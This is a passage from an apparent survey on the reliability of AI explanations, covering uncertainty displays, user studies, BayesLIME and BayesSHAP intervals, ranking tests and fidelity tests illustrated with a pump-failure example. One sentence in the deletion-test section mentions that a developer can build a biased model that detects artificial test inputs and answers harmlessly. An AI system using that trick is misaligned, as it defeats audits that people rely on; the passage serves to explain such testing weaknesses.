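The review *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024) noted a lack of studies on how people respond when a system shows them the uncertainty of its explanations. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) ran a study of nearly this kind, using vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and written explanations instead of attributions. Their participants could not see the images, which put them in the position of a blind person asking about a photo.

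The researchers gave each explanation two scores. For "visual fidelity", a language model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a model with access to the image answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For "contrastiveness", software hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option. The score is the chosen answer's share of the total support.

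In one example, a model is given a photo of a building with a clock and incorrectly answers that the time of day is noon instead of afternoon. Its explanation mentions shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak, but not the time on the clock. Visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57. The average of visual fidelity and contrastiveness is 0.54, and their product is 0.29.

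Visual fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the image, not how well it matches what the model computed. A model could reach its answer by a shortcut and then write an accurate description of the image.

For the main experiment, He and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two collections, with 30 participants per collection in each condition. Participants saw the question, the model's answer and the explanation, and some also saw a score. They then judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. On A-OKVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone. Over-reliance, the rate at which participants believed wrong answers, fell by 15.4 points, and under-reliance, the rate at which they rejected correct ones, fell by 5.3 points.

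Each score on its own reduced over-reliance by only about 2 to 4 points. A control group that saw random numbers did worse than the groups that saw real scores, so showing a number was not enough. These figures exclude "unsure" responses.

Another experiment tested whether calibration mattered. All participants saw the same wording, "AI Confidence that the explanation is accurate", but the number came from visual fidelity, contrastiveness, their average or their product. Participants tended to do better when the calibration error was lower, and it explained about 60% of the variance in both accuracy and over-reliance. That percentage is a rough estimate because the experiment compared only four kinds of score.

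The label's wording refers to the accuracy of the explanation, but the researchers calculated ECE against whether the model's answer was correct. An explanation can describe a photo accurately and still accompany a wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that people benefit from a number that tracks whether the prediction is correct, but it doesn't show that they would benefit from a calibrated score for the explanation itself.

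These scores in effect estimate prediction confidence from the text of the explanation, so the natural comparison is with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For LLaVA, one of the three models in the study, this probability had a calibration error of 0.046 on A-OKVQA, much better than the product's 0.164. On a harder collection of university-level questions, the product did better, with an error of 0.144 compared with 0.356 for the model's probability.

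The calibration of a combined score also depended on the task. Across the three models, averaging the two scores gave a lower calibration error on A-OKVQA than multiplying them (0.084 against 0.184), but multiplying them gave a lower error on the harder questions (0.182 against 0.343). The product is never higher than the average, so it is probably better calibrated where models are often wrong.

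Careful wording may not be enough to stop operators from misreading a label. When He and colleagues relabelled visual fidelity scores as contrastiveness or "AI confidence" without changing the numbers, accuracy and over-reliance barely changed. Participants seem to have followed the number and paid little attention to its name. An engineer who sees "95%" next to a list of reasons could likewise treat a figure about reruns as a figure about the pump. Replacing the visual fidelity number with a description of which details the checking model had confirmed improved judgements somewhat, but a similar description of contrastiveness made them worse.

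An audit can also go wrong because the reference answers are wrong. On VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind and low-vision people, the scores for GPT-4o's explanations were often higher when its answers were marked incorrect. An annotator reviewed 20 "incorrect" answers with high visual fidelity and judged 12 valid. In one case, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" where the dataset expected "tall buildings". The pump audit has the same weakness because it depends on the high-precision computation being precise.

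### Trust ratings for models that show uncertainty

Researchers also call people's trust "calibrated" when they trust a system about as much as it deserves. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested this with 196 online participants, who played an entrepreneur choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits. All of them rated two systems from accuracy figures alone. They trusted the system with 95% test accuracy and 90% validation accuracy more than the one with 99% and 80%. A drop as large as the second system's can mean that a model has memorised its examples.

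The 100 participants in the visual group then saw two more systems with equal accuracy, each with a map of the digits it had classified. The maps, made with a method called Unsupervised DeepView, marked each digit as certain or uncertain. Participants placed more trust in the system with fewer uncertain digits. Its average rating was 2.91, compared with 3.51 for the other system, on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust.

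Newen and colleagues take this as support for trust calibration, but the systems differed in two ways. One sensibly marked badly written digits as uncertain, and the other did the opposite. Of the 85 participants who said what they had relied on, 36 named the amount of certainty or uncertainty on the map and 29 named the individual images and their labels. People who only count uncertain points would also favor a system that hid its uncertainty.

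"Uncertain" also had two meanings on this map, either that the model was unsure or that somebody could easily manipulate the image to fool it. A viewer could not tell from a mark which meaning applied, although an unsure model calls for a second look at the digit and the risk of manipulation calls for better security.

Compared with accuracy figures alone, the map made no clear difference to participants' satisfaction with the explanation or to their trust in it. Mistrust was slightly higher with the map. The paper describes this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study collected only ratings and did not ask participants to accept or reject particular predictions, so it cannot show whether the map would reduce over-reliance.

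*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small study of how medical experts responded to individual predictions. The experts saw images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the mistake even for an expert who interpreted the scores correctly.

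### Using the model's uncertainty as a substitute

Checking an explanation's stability or fidelity takes many extra runs of the model, which may be too slow for a system that explains thousands of cases a day. Estimating the model's uncertainty about its prediction often takes much less computation. If explanations tend to be bad when this uncertainty is high, it could also serve as a warning about the explanation.

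A predicted risk of 54% can be uncertain in two ways. It might come from thousands of similar pumps, just over half of which failed. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcomes, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The pump might instead be of a type that was rare in the training data, so that 54% is close to a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement between the trees. If half the trees predict a risk of 10% and half predict 98%, the average is 54%, but the epistemic uncertainty about this pump is high.

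Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using epistemic uncertainty to decide which cases to explain. They sorted cases from three datasets (wine, beans and rice) into low, medium and high uncertainty, then added a little random noise to the inputs. SHAP's ranking of the features changed least for low-uncertainty cases and by far the most for high-uncertainty ones.

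They then tested the method as a filter, counting an explanation as stable if its ranking stayed close enough to the one for the original input. After they dropped the most uncertain half of the cases, 99.6% of the remaining explanations were stable for beans, 100% for rice and 73.5% for wine. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 81%, 88% and 64% were stable before filtering. For wine, then, filtering raised the stable share by about nine points, and more than half of the explanations it dropped were stable.

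The filter's test may also overstate how well the filter works. It pooled copies of each case at ten noise levels and measured uncertainty on those noisy copies, so the filter could have succeeded partly by recognising heavily distorted inputs. The comparison of low, medium and high groups does not have this problem, because it measured uncertainty on the original cases. Both tests concern small changes to the input, not reruns on the same input.

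Mikriukov and colleagues also tested fidelity by replacing each case's top features with typical values. The model's output moved much more for cases with low uncertainty, which the researchers take as a sign that those explanations had found the features that mattered. The difference could also arise because a forest's output is often near the middle of the scale when its trees disagree, so replacing even the right features may move it only a little. Comparing this with the effect of replacing other features in the same case would help to separate the two possibilities. The researchers also added meaningless features to the data, and these received more of the credit in explanations of uncertain cases, which supports the link between uncertainty and fidelity more directly.

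Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose a rule that uses both kinds of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the only explanation the system gives is that the model lacks relevant training data. Otherwise, it shows a list of features if aleatoric uncertainty is low and a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high. Their counterfactual is the most similar training case with a different label. If the model has seen many pumps like the one at 54%, the engineer might get a comparison with a nearly identical pump that did not fail.

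The evidence for the rule is mixed. On ten tabular datasets, the researchers estimated aleatoric uncertainty in three ways and compared it with how much SHAP's attributions changed for nearby inputs. Higher uncertainty went with less stable attributions in 27 of the 30 combinations of dataset and method, but only three of the correlations reached 0.5. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised the correlation from −0.31 to 0.52 for one method on the wine data, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.17 for another on the iris data. The paper's case for withholding explanations altogether relies on plots of how many explanations each threshold would reject and on two striking examples, one of them a glass sample that looks nothing like the training data.

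Low uncertainty is weaker evidence about an explanation's stability than high uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 90% or at most 10%) with uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Reruns of SHAP generally agreed more for the confident predictions. But the rankings for some confident predictions varied about as much as the study's randomised baselines, and on one large credit dataset, rankings were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones with several types of model. The researchers suggest that when several features have nearly equal attributions, small random changes are enough to reorder them, however confident the prediction.

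Language models show a similar pattern. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), BERT, an older text classifier, had a flip rate of 0.475. The flip rate measures how unstable explanations are under small changes to the text. It was still 0.471 in the cases where BERT's prediction stayed the same.

High epistemic uncertainty is still a good reason to warn an operator. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that explaining a prediction the model is unsure about can convey false confidence. That would be true even if the list of top features were perfectly stable. The warning should describe the problem it detects, for example "the model has seen few pumps like this one". A team would need to audit the uncertainty score on its own data before relabelling it as explanation confidence. Mikriukov and colleagues had to set the threshold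 separately for each dataset, and no threshold worked well on the wine data.

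## Whether the same top features would appear again

An engineer who gets a list of reasons for a pump's risk score may want to know whether the list would be the same tomorrow. Software that explains the same score twice can rank the features differently because it draws different random samples. The list can also change because someone retrained the model or a sensor reading was slightly wrong. Extra computation removes only the variation from random sampling, so anyone who calls an explanation stable has to specify which kind of change they mean.

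### Error bars for a single explanation

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate attributions from random variations of a case. Another set of variations would give slightly different attributions, but the usual output doesn't show how different. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which add this information.

Both methods treat the model's output for a variation $z$ as a weighted sum plus an error:

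$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the row of ones and zeros marking which features kept their original values, $\phi$ holds the attributions, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the variation. The error $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the linear formula and the model's output, and $\sigma^2$ sets its typical size. Dividing by $\pi(z)$ allows larger errors for variations with less weight.

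Before any data come in, the methods assume that each attribution comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and they assume almost nothing about $\sigma^2$ itself. Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the model's outputs. For a given $\sigma^2$, a set of attributions becomes less probable as this sum grows:

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\bigl(f(z_k) - \phi^{\top} z_k\bigr)^2 + \|\phi\|^2$$

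The sum is LIME's own objective plus a penalty on large coefficients. The most probable attributions, $\hat\phi$, are therefore the ones LIME would report anyway if it used that penalty. Their uncertainty depends on how steeply the sum rises around its minimum:

$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, \text{data} \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\; \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^{\top} \Pi Z + I)^{-1}$$

$Z$ stacks the rows $z_k$, $\Pi$ has the rows' weights on its diagonal, and $I$ comes from the penalty. The variance of each attribution is $\sigma^2$ times its diagonal entry in $V$, and that entry shrinks as samples accumulate. With many samples, the 95% credible interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that this interval contains the value that unlimited sampling would give.

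In an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the intervals from 100 variations overlapped too much to show which feature was the most important. With 2,000, they were narrow enough to show that the defendant's sex was the most important.

Slack and colleagues also checked the calibration of these intervals by computing 95% intervals from 100 variations and counting how often they contained the attribution from 10,000 variations. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 95.5% of the time on COMPAS and 96.9% on German Credit, a dataset of loan applications. BayesSHAP's did so 87.9% and 89.6% of the time, so its intervals were somewhat too narrow on these data. Because the check compares a short run with a long run of the same method, it tests whether the numbers would recur, not whether the method suits the model.

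### Misfit does not shrink with more samples

The error term matters because a linear formula may describe the model poorly even when the software fits it precisely. For example, a score might be 0.4 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of A and B are equally likely and equally weighted, the best linear fit is −0.1 + 0.2A + 0.2B. This formula is wrong by 0.1 for every combination, such as when both features are present and it gives 0.3 instead of 0.4.

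Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 narrows the interval for A's attribution from about 0.2 ± 0.04 to about 0.2 ± 0.004, but the formula is still wrong by 0.1 everywhere. BayesLIME therefore reports the misfit separately, as a distribution for $\varepsilon$. As samples increase, the spread of this distribution settles at the size of the error that no linear formula can remove. An operator who saw only the interval for A would miss this error.

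The intervals alone do not make an explanation more stable, because $\hat\phi$ is the same estimate as before. Slack and colleagues found that their versions changed less than the originals between nearly identical cases, with stability 53% higher on average, but in that comparison they also chose the variations by "focused sampling", which more often selects variations whose output the current fit predicts with the least certainty. For photos of French bulldogs, the fit settled within a couple of hundred runs of the model with focused sampling, compared with over 1,000 with random sampling.

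### How many samples are enough

The same reasoning gives a formula for the number of samples. In a random variation, each feature keeps its original value about half the time, so its 0-or-1 entry has a variance of 1/4. Dividing by that variance puts a 4 in the variance of each attribution after $N$ samples:

$$\text{Var}(\phi_i) \approx \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N}$$

Here $s^2$ is the average squared misfit, weighted by $\pi$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Suppose the software has already drawn $S$ samples and the user wants an interval of $\pm W$. The standard deviation then has to be $W/z$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for $N$ and subtracting the samples already drawn gives the extra number needed:

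$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

With $s^2 = 0.02$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and $S = 200$, the results are as follows.

| Interval | Total samples | Extra samples |
|---|---|---|
| ± 0.04 | 384 | 184 |
| ± 0.02 | 1,537 | 1,337 |
| ± 0.01 | 6,147 | 5,947 |

Halving the interval's width requires four times as many samples in total. The paper calls $W$ the "width" of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. A user who wants an interval 0.02 wide should enter 0.01, which requires 5,947 extra samples rather than the 1,337 needed for 0.02.

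The number of samples needed also varies greatly between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues found that the loosest of six precision targets took from 200 to 5,000 samples, and stricter targets took up to 20,000. Software that uses the same number for every case will therefore explain some cases much more precisely than others. Teams could instead set a target precision and let the number of samples vary.

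### Testing the order of the list

Goldwasser and Hooker test the ranking of features using the size of each attribution and its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value). Intervals for individual features don't directly show whether the top three are correct.

To check the order of the list, their procedure first compares the top feature with every feature below it. If the top feature scores higher than all of them by a statistically significant margin, the procedure verifies its rank and moves on to the second feature. It stops when it reaches a rank it cannot verify. At a 5% error level, there is at most a 5% chance that the verified part of the ranking contains a mistake.

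The second procedure tests whether the listed features belong on the list, regardless of their order. The user fixes the length of the list in advance, say at five features, and the procedure compares each listed feature with each unlisted one. This is often the more useful test for a report that doesn't number its reasons, since two listed features can be nearly tied without casting doubt on whether either belongs on the list.

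Both procedures correct for the possibility that a feature may have ranked first partly through luck in the sampling. When the runner-up is its closest rival, they in effect require the two attributions to differ by 1.96 standard errors of the difference at the 5% level, rather than the 1.64 that a simple one-sided test requires.

Suppose the software had estimated the attributions for the pump at 54% by random sampling, with a standard error of 0.02 for each. The standard error of the difference between two attributions is then $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$. Vibration leads service by 0.16 − 0.075 = 0.085, which gives $z = 0.085/0.028 \approx 3.0$. Service leads temperature by only 0.025, which gives $z \approx 0.9$.

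| Comparison | Gap | $z$ with standard errors of 0.02 | $z$ with sixteen times the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration and service | 0.085 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Service and temperature | 0.025 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Vibration would rank first again, but the software cannot determine which feature ranks second. A report listing only the top feature would therefore be reliable, while one listing the top two might show temperature instead of service on the next run. In a report listing all three of the model's features, only the order of the last two could change.

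Taking sixteen times as many samples would cut the standard errors from 0.02 to 0.005, enough to separate service from temperature. Five times as many would raise the expected $z$ to about 2.0, but the actual $z$ would still fall below 1.96 about half the time. The report could instead list the two features as tied, which requires no extra samples. The engineer would lose little information, since their attributions differ by only 2.5 points.

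Real explanations can be less secure than the pump's. Goldwasser and Hooker estimated Shapley values for a neural network trained on German Credit, which has 1,000 applications and 20 features, using the default number of samples in the standard SHAP software. At the 5% error level, they could not verify the top feature on over 25% of the inputs they tested. On the median input, they could verify one place in the ranking. Where the top feature was unverified, it may still have been the right one, but the samples were too few to rule out another feature in first place.

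The tests assume that the estimates are independent and roughly normal. KernelSHAP slightly violates the first assumption because it uses the same samples for every feature. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore explained 30 inputs from each of five datasets 50 times each. For every input, the share of runs with a mistake in a verified ranking stayed at or below the chosen error level.

Drawing more samples until the test passes produces too many false verifications, because every extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the software checks. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features it cannot separate and draws a new set that should be large enough to separate them. On one case from a census dataset, StableSHAP needed only its initial 100 samples for marital status,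 which was far ahead, and drew more for features whose places were in doubt. SPRT-SHAP often ran out of samples before it could verify the order of the top five, so software that uses it must be able to report that a ranking is unresolved.

### Retraining the model

Even an exact explanation of the current model may not hold for the next one the data team trains. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) ask how far a trained model's explanation might be from that of the unknown best possible model. For cases where exact Bayesian calculation is impractical, they propose conformal explanation intervals, a method that estimates this error by running the training process on synthetic data for which the correct explanation is known.

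The software first trains a model on the real data and explains it. It then draws an invented model at random from a prior, a distribution of models the team considers plausible. It uses the invented model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs, and trains a second model on those inputs and outcomes. Since the invented model is known, the software can measure the distance between its explanation and the second model's. It does this for, say, 100 invented models.

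For 95% confidence and 100 rehearsals, the software takes the 96th smallest distance. If that distance were 0.04 for the pump's vibration attribution, the interval would be 0.16 ± 0.04, or 0.12 to 0.20.

Retraining many times on the real data and measuring the spread is simpler but can fail badly. Marx and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. Simple intervals based on 100 refitted models were meant to contain the true explanation 95% of the time but did so only 51% of the time. Conformal intervals contained it 96% of the time and were about four times as wide. The fitting method tends to split the weight between two nearly identical features, even when only one of them affects the outcome. Every refitted model can then make the same mistake, so a wrong explanation can look reliable because the models agree on it.

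The 95% guarantee for conformal intervals is an average over models drawn from the prior, so coverage for a particular dataset may be lower. The guarantee also depends on a sensible prior. In the simulations, the intervals still contained the true explanation at least 98% of the time when the prior had the wrong mean or variance. But a plausible prior is hard to specify for a neural network with thousands of weights.

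In a real dataset about cars' fuel consumption, the method showed that engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance with little uncertainty. In another about proteins, the intervals overlapped too much to rank the features with any confidence. These results concern each feature's average importance across a dataset, which is usually steadier than its attribution for a single case.

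Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, study the variation between models that a team could have trained. They train an ensemble, a group of models of the same type, each with a different subset of the training data and different random starting values. Computing the attributions for a case with every model gives a spread of values for each feature. In their experiments, going beyond about 60 models hardly improved the estimate of that spread.

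On a census dataset, the variance of exact Shapley values across an ensemble of tree-based models was more than five times as high for cases where the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly. Some of this follows from additivity, because if the predictions differ and the reference predictions are similar, at least some of the attributions must differ too. SmoothGrad, an explanation method for neural networks, showed no such increase in variance.

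Attributions can also differ between models that make the same prediction. In the earlier example of the old pump hall, two models predict 54%, but one attributes 7.5 points to service and the other attributes them to location.

Shaikhina and colleagues prove that if an ensemble predicts the average of its members' scores, its Shapley values are the averages of the members' Shapley values. An ensemble of the two pump models would therefore attribute 3.75 points to service and 3.75 to location. High temperature, at +5 in both models, would move from third place to second. A report could also show the spread, for example "service, +3.75 points (0 to 7.5 across models)". Without the spread, the engineer could take service and location for two minor reasons, when the models differ on which one matters.

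The two approaches also suit different users. An operator who has to act on the current model's score needs to know which features that model relied on, even if a better model would rely on others. Someone using the list to learn about pumps has more reason to worry if retraining changes it.

### Errors in the inputs

Even a fixed model with exact attributions can give a different list of top features if a reading is wrong. If each extra degree adds 0.4 points to a pump's risk and the temperature sensor is accurate to ±3 degrees, the temperature attribution is uncertain by ±1.2 points. A better sensor could reduce this uncertainty, but using more samples in the explainer would not help.

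Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, compare two ways to handle such errors. The "Show" display simulates many possible readings, computes the attributions for each, and prints the resulting uncertainty next to each attribution. The "Suppress" display changes the explanation so that it relies less on uncertain readings. It does this by adding a penalty to LIME's fit:

$$\sum_k \pi_k \bigl(f(x_k) - w^{\top} x_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2$$

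Here $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in its reading, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large coefficient on a noisy feature adds a large penalty, so the fit moves some of the credit to other features.

In one example, a model rates a wine from its chemical measurements. Alcohol has the largest attribution at +2.5, but its measurement is uncertain. Suppression cuts alcohol's attribution to +1.3 and raises sulphur dioxide's from +0.9 to +1.4, which puts sulphur dioxide first. The wine model hasn't changed and may still depend heavily on alcohol. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and propose training the model itself with a similar penalty, so that both the model and its explanation rely less on noisy readings.

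Online participants tested the displays by playing quality inspectors who decided whether to accept or reject wines. The analysis covered 131 people, who each used two of five displays and judged 15 wines with each. All the wines were close to the threshold for acceptance, and two of the five measurements were uncertain.

| Display | Average correct decisions out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Attributions only | 12.6 |
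| Show uncertainty | 12.0 |
| Suppress uncertain features | 13.9 |
| Suppress and show what remains | 13.6 |

Showing the uncertainty did not produce more correct decisions than showing attributions alone, and it added about three seconds to a decision that usually took 15. Suppression alone increased the number of correct decisions, and participants also reported more trust and confidence. The combined display did not clearly produce more correct decisions than attributions alone.

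The experiment cannot show that suppression helps people judge a model, because every prediction was on the correct side of the threshold. Participants were told that the system could be wrong, but anyone who always followed its predictions would have made all 15 decisions correctly. A display that only made people more willing to agree would therefore have looked like an improvement. If some predictions had been wrong, the same effect could have increased over-reliance.

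Interviews with 12 other people suggest why the extra numbers were hard to use. One participant became less certain about the total score after seeing the uncertainty of each attribution, although the screen had already shown the total uncertainty, which included them. Another noticed that the components didn't add up to the total. When errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the total, so components of ±3 and ±4 give a total of ±5. A third expected the vinegar reading to improve the wine and disliked its attribution of −0.1. Since the uncertainty was ±1.0, she added 1.0 to her estimate, which made the explanation fit her expectation.

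### Rounding an input

Inputs can also lose precision before they reach the model, for example when a data team replaces exact ages with age bands. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how this affects SHAP and LIME explanations of a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands. With three bands of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everybody under about 41.

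Any two runs of an explainer differ slightly, so Patel first reran both explainers on the original data to measure how much the attributions change when the data doesn't (the "noise floor"). Patel then explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people twice, once with exact ages and once with rounded ages.

Predictions hardly changed. Depending on the bands, between 0.8% and 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class, and the model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.914 to no less than 0.910. The explanations changed much more, which a team that checked only the predictions would have missed. The typical change in SHAP's age attribution was 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor. Between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class but had a larger change in attribution than almost any that a rerun produced.

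However, the median overlap between the top three features before and after rounding was 100% for both explainers and every set of bands. With the coarsest equal-width bands, age moved by at least one place in SHAP's ranking for 80% of people, but mostly below the top three. An operator who reads only the names of the top three features would usually see no change, but one who uses the size of the age attribution to justify a decision could be quoting a number that depends on the choice of bands.

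LIME's age attribution changed by more than its noise floor in only two of the six sets of bands. LIME's reruns varied much more than SHAP's at the study's settings, so this does not mean LIME is more dependable. Without the rerun check, Patel could have reported all six changes as effects of rounding, even though four were no larger than the differences a user would have seen by running LIME twice.

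The SHAP changes are not simply errors either, because the model received a different input. Patel shows that rounding the age inside the system gives exactly the same KernelSHAP result as explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against a reference population with rounded ages. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so its numbers may not apply to pumps, but the rerun check does. If vibration's attribution falls from +16 points on Monday to +14 on Friday, and reruns on unchanged data often differ by 2 points, the engineer has no reason to think the pump has changed.

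### What a narrow interval leaves open

If the software always uses the 20 reference pumps from the earlier example, it gives service 4.5 points, instead of the 7.5 it gives with the whole fleet, and puts temperature second. More samples would narrow the interval around 4.5 without moving it closer to 7.5, and the ranking tests would eventually verify that temperature ranks second.

That ranking would be correct for the 20 pumps but would mislead an engineer who thinks the comparison is with the whole fleet. Even an exact figure for the fleet would describe only the model's score. The engineer could not use an interval of 7.5 ± 0.1 points, however precise, to determine whether servicing the pumps less often would prevent failures.

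## Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model computes. Testing this means using the attributions to predict how the model will behave, then running the model and comparing. Rerunning the explanation software doesn't test fidelity. There are many fidelity tests, and they can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Why fidelity has no single measure

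For the pump with a 54% risk of failure, LIME attributes 15 points of the score to recent service and SHAP attributes 7.5. Deleting the service from the pump's record lowers the score by 15 points, which is exactly LIME's figure and twice SHAP's.

Suppose an engineer instead copies in the service records of many random pumps from the fleet, one at a time. Half the fleet was serviced, so the score falls by 15 points about half the time and otherwise stays the same. The average fall is 7.5 points, which is SHAP's figure.

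Both sets of attributions describe the model correctly, but they describe different changes to the input. Anyone who tests fidelity therefore has to choose the changes first. A measure called infidelity makes this choice explicit. Sarpong and Commey give it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is an amount subtracted from the inputs, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual fall. The measure averages the squared error over the changes the tester selects, so lower is better. If the only change is to remove the recent service, LIME's squared error is 0 and SHAP's is (0.075 − 0.15)², or about 0.0056.

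Checking that the attributions add up can't replace a fidelity test, because SHAP attributions add up by construction. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that popular fidelity measures correlate only weakly with each other, so the best method on one is often the worst on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting any conflicts between them.

### The fit of a local surrogate

LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the real model near one case. To test it, the software runs both models on the same variations of the case and calculates how much of the variation in the real model's output the surrogate reproduces:

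$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \pi_k\,(f(x_k) - g(x_k))^2}{\sum_k \pi_k\,(f(x_k) - \bar f)^2}$$

$g$ is the surrogate, $\pi_k$ is the weight of each variation, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A perfect fit gives an $R^2$ of 1. The score in the earlier example is 0.4 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Its best linear fit was wrong by 0.1 for each of the four combinations, so the squared errors add up to 0.04. The squared distances of the outputs from their average of 0.1 add up to 0.12. $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.12, or about 0.67.

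An explanation with a high $R^2$ can still be misleading if the variations cover too wide a range. Suppose a model's risk score rises by one point per degree from 20 to 100 degrees, except between 70 and 80, where it is flat. A straight line fitted over the whole range has an $R^2$ above 0.98 and a slope of about 0.8 points per degree. But warming or cooling a 75-degree pump by a few degrees would not change its score.

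*To trust or not to trust an explanation* scores surrogates in a related way, by checking whether they put the variations in the same class as the model does. In one example, a random forest predicts from ten features whether someone is a frequent consumer of caffeine. LIME's explanation scored 0.762 and SHAP's 0.375. However, the variations came from LIME's sampling scheme, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours LIME because it fits its surrogate to such points. SHAP did better when the researchers used each explanation to work out which inputs would move the case to the boundary between classes.

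### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces the top-ranked feature with a reference value, runs the model again, then replaces the second feature as well, and so on. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly at first. The table shows this test for the pump at 54%, with fleet averages as the reference values.

| Features replaced | Listed order (vibration, service, temperature) | Reverse order |
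|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Two | 0.305 | 0.415 |
| All three | 0.255 | 0.255 |

The usual summary of these scores is the area under their curve, and a lower area is better. With the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the area is 0.36 for the listed order and 0.43 for the reverse order.

An insertion test starts from the reference and restores the features one at a time. In the listed order, the score rises from 0.255 to 0.415, 0.49 and 0.54. A quick rise is good in this test. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, reduce a similar test to one number by squaring the gap to the final score after each step and summing the squares. This gives about 0.018 for the listed order and 0.081 for the reverse.

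Deletion can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a model uses both "motor on" and "shaft speed", and the test changes the first to "off". The input now describes a pump that is switched off but turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The training data contains no such pump, so a large change in the model's score may reflect the strange input rather than the importance of the feature. A developer can also manipulate explanations, for example by building a biased model that detects such artificial inputs and gives harmless answers to them.

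One remedy is remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester deletes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model, and checks whether its accuracy falls more than it does after deleting features at random. The new model is trained on data with these gaps, so they no longer fall outside its training data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a lot of computation and examines a different model from the one in use. If a pump has several identical vibration sensors and the old model used only one, the new model could use another without losing accuracy, and the test would count a correct attribution as wrong.

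Ordinary deletion has a similar problem with overlapping evidence. Suppose a score is 0.4 when either A or B is present and 0 when neither is, and a case has both. Deleting either one alone leaves the score unchanged. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.2, which is a reasonable description of the model, but a test that deletes only the top feature would show no effect.

### Comparison with a known answer

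Testers can also check an explanation using a model built to rely on a known feature. In Sarpong and Commey's version for text, researchers plant a word in the training data that reveals the correct label, confirm that the trained model relies on the word, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A team working on pumps could add a meaningless tag to the records of failed pumps, train a model, and run the same two checks.

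Testers need to confirm that the model relies on the planted feature. For example, a team might simulate pumps that fail only because of vibration and expect every explanation to list vibration first. If motor current rises and falls with vibration, the model may have learned to use current instead. An explanation that lists current first would then describe the model correctly but fail the test.

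Comparing explanations with human judgements has the same weakness. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that highlights the boat will seem plausible to people but won't be faithful to what the model uses. Even a sound test covers only the kind of pattern the team planted, and an obvious tag is easier to find than a subtle interaction between sensors.

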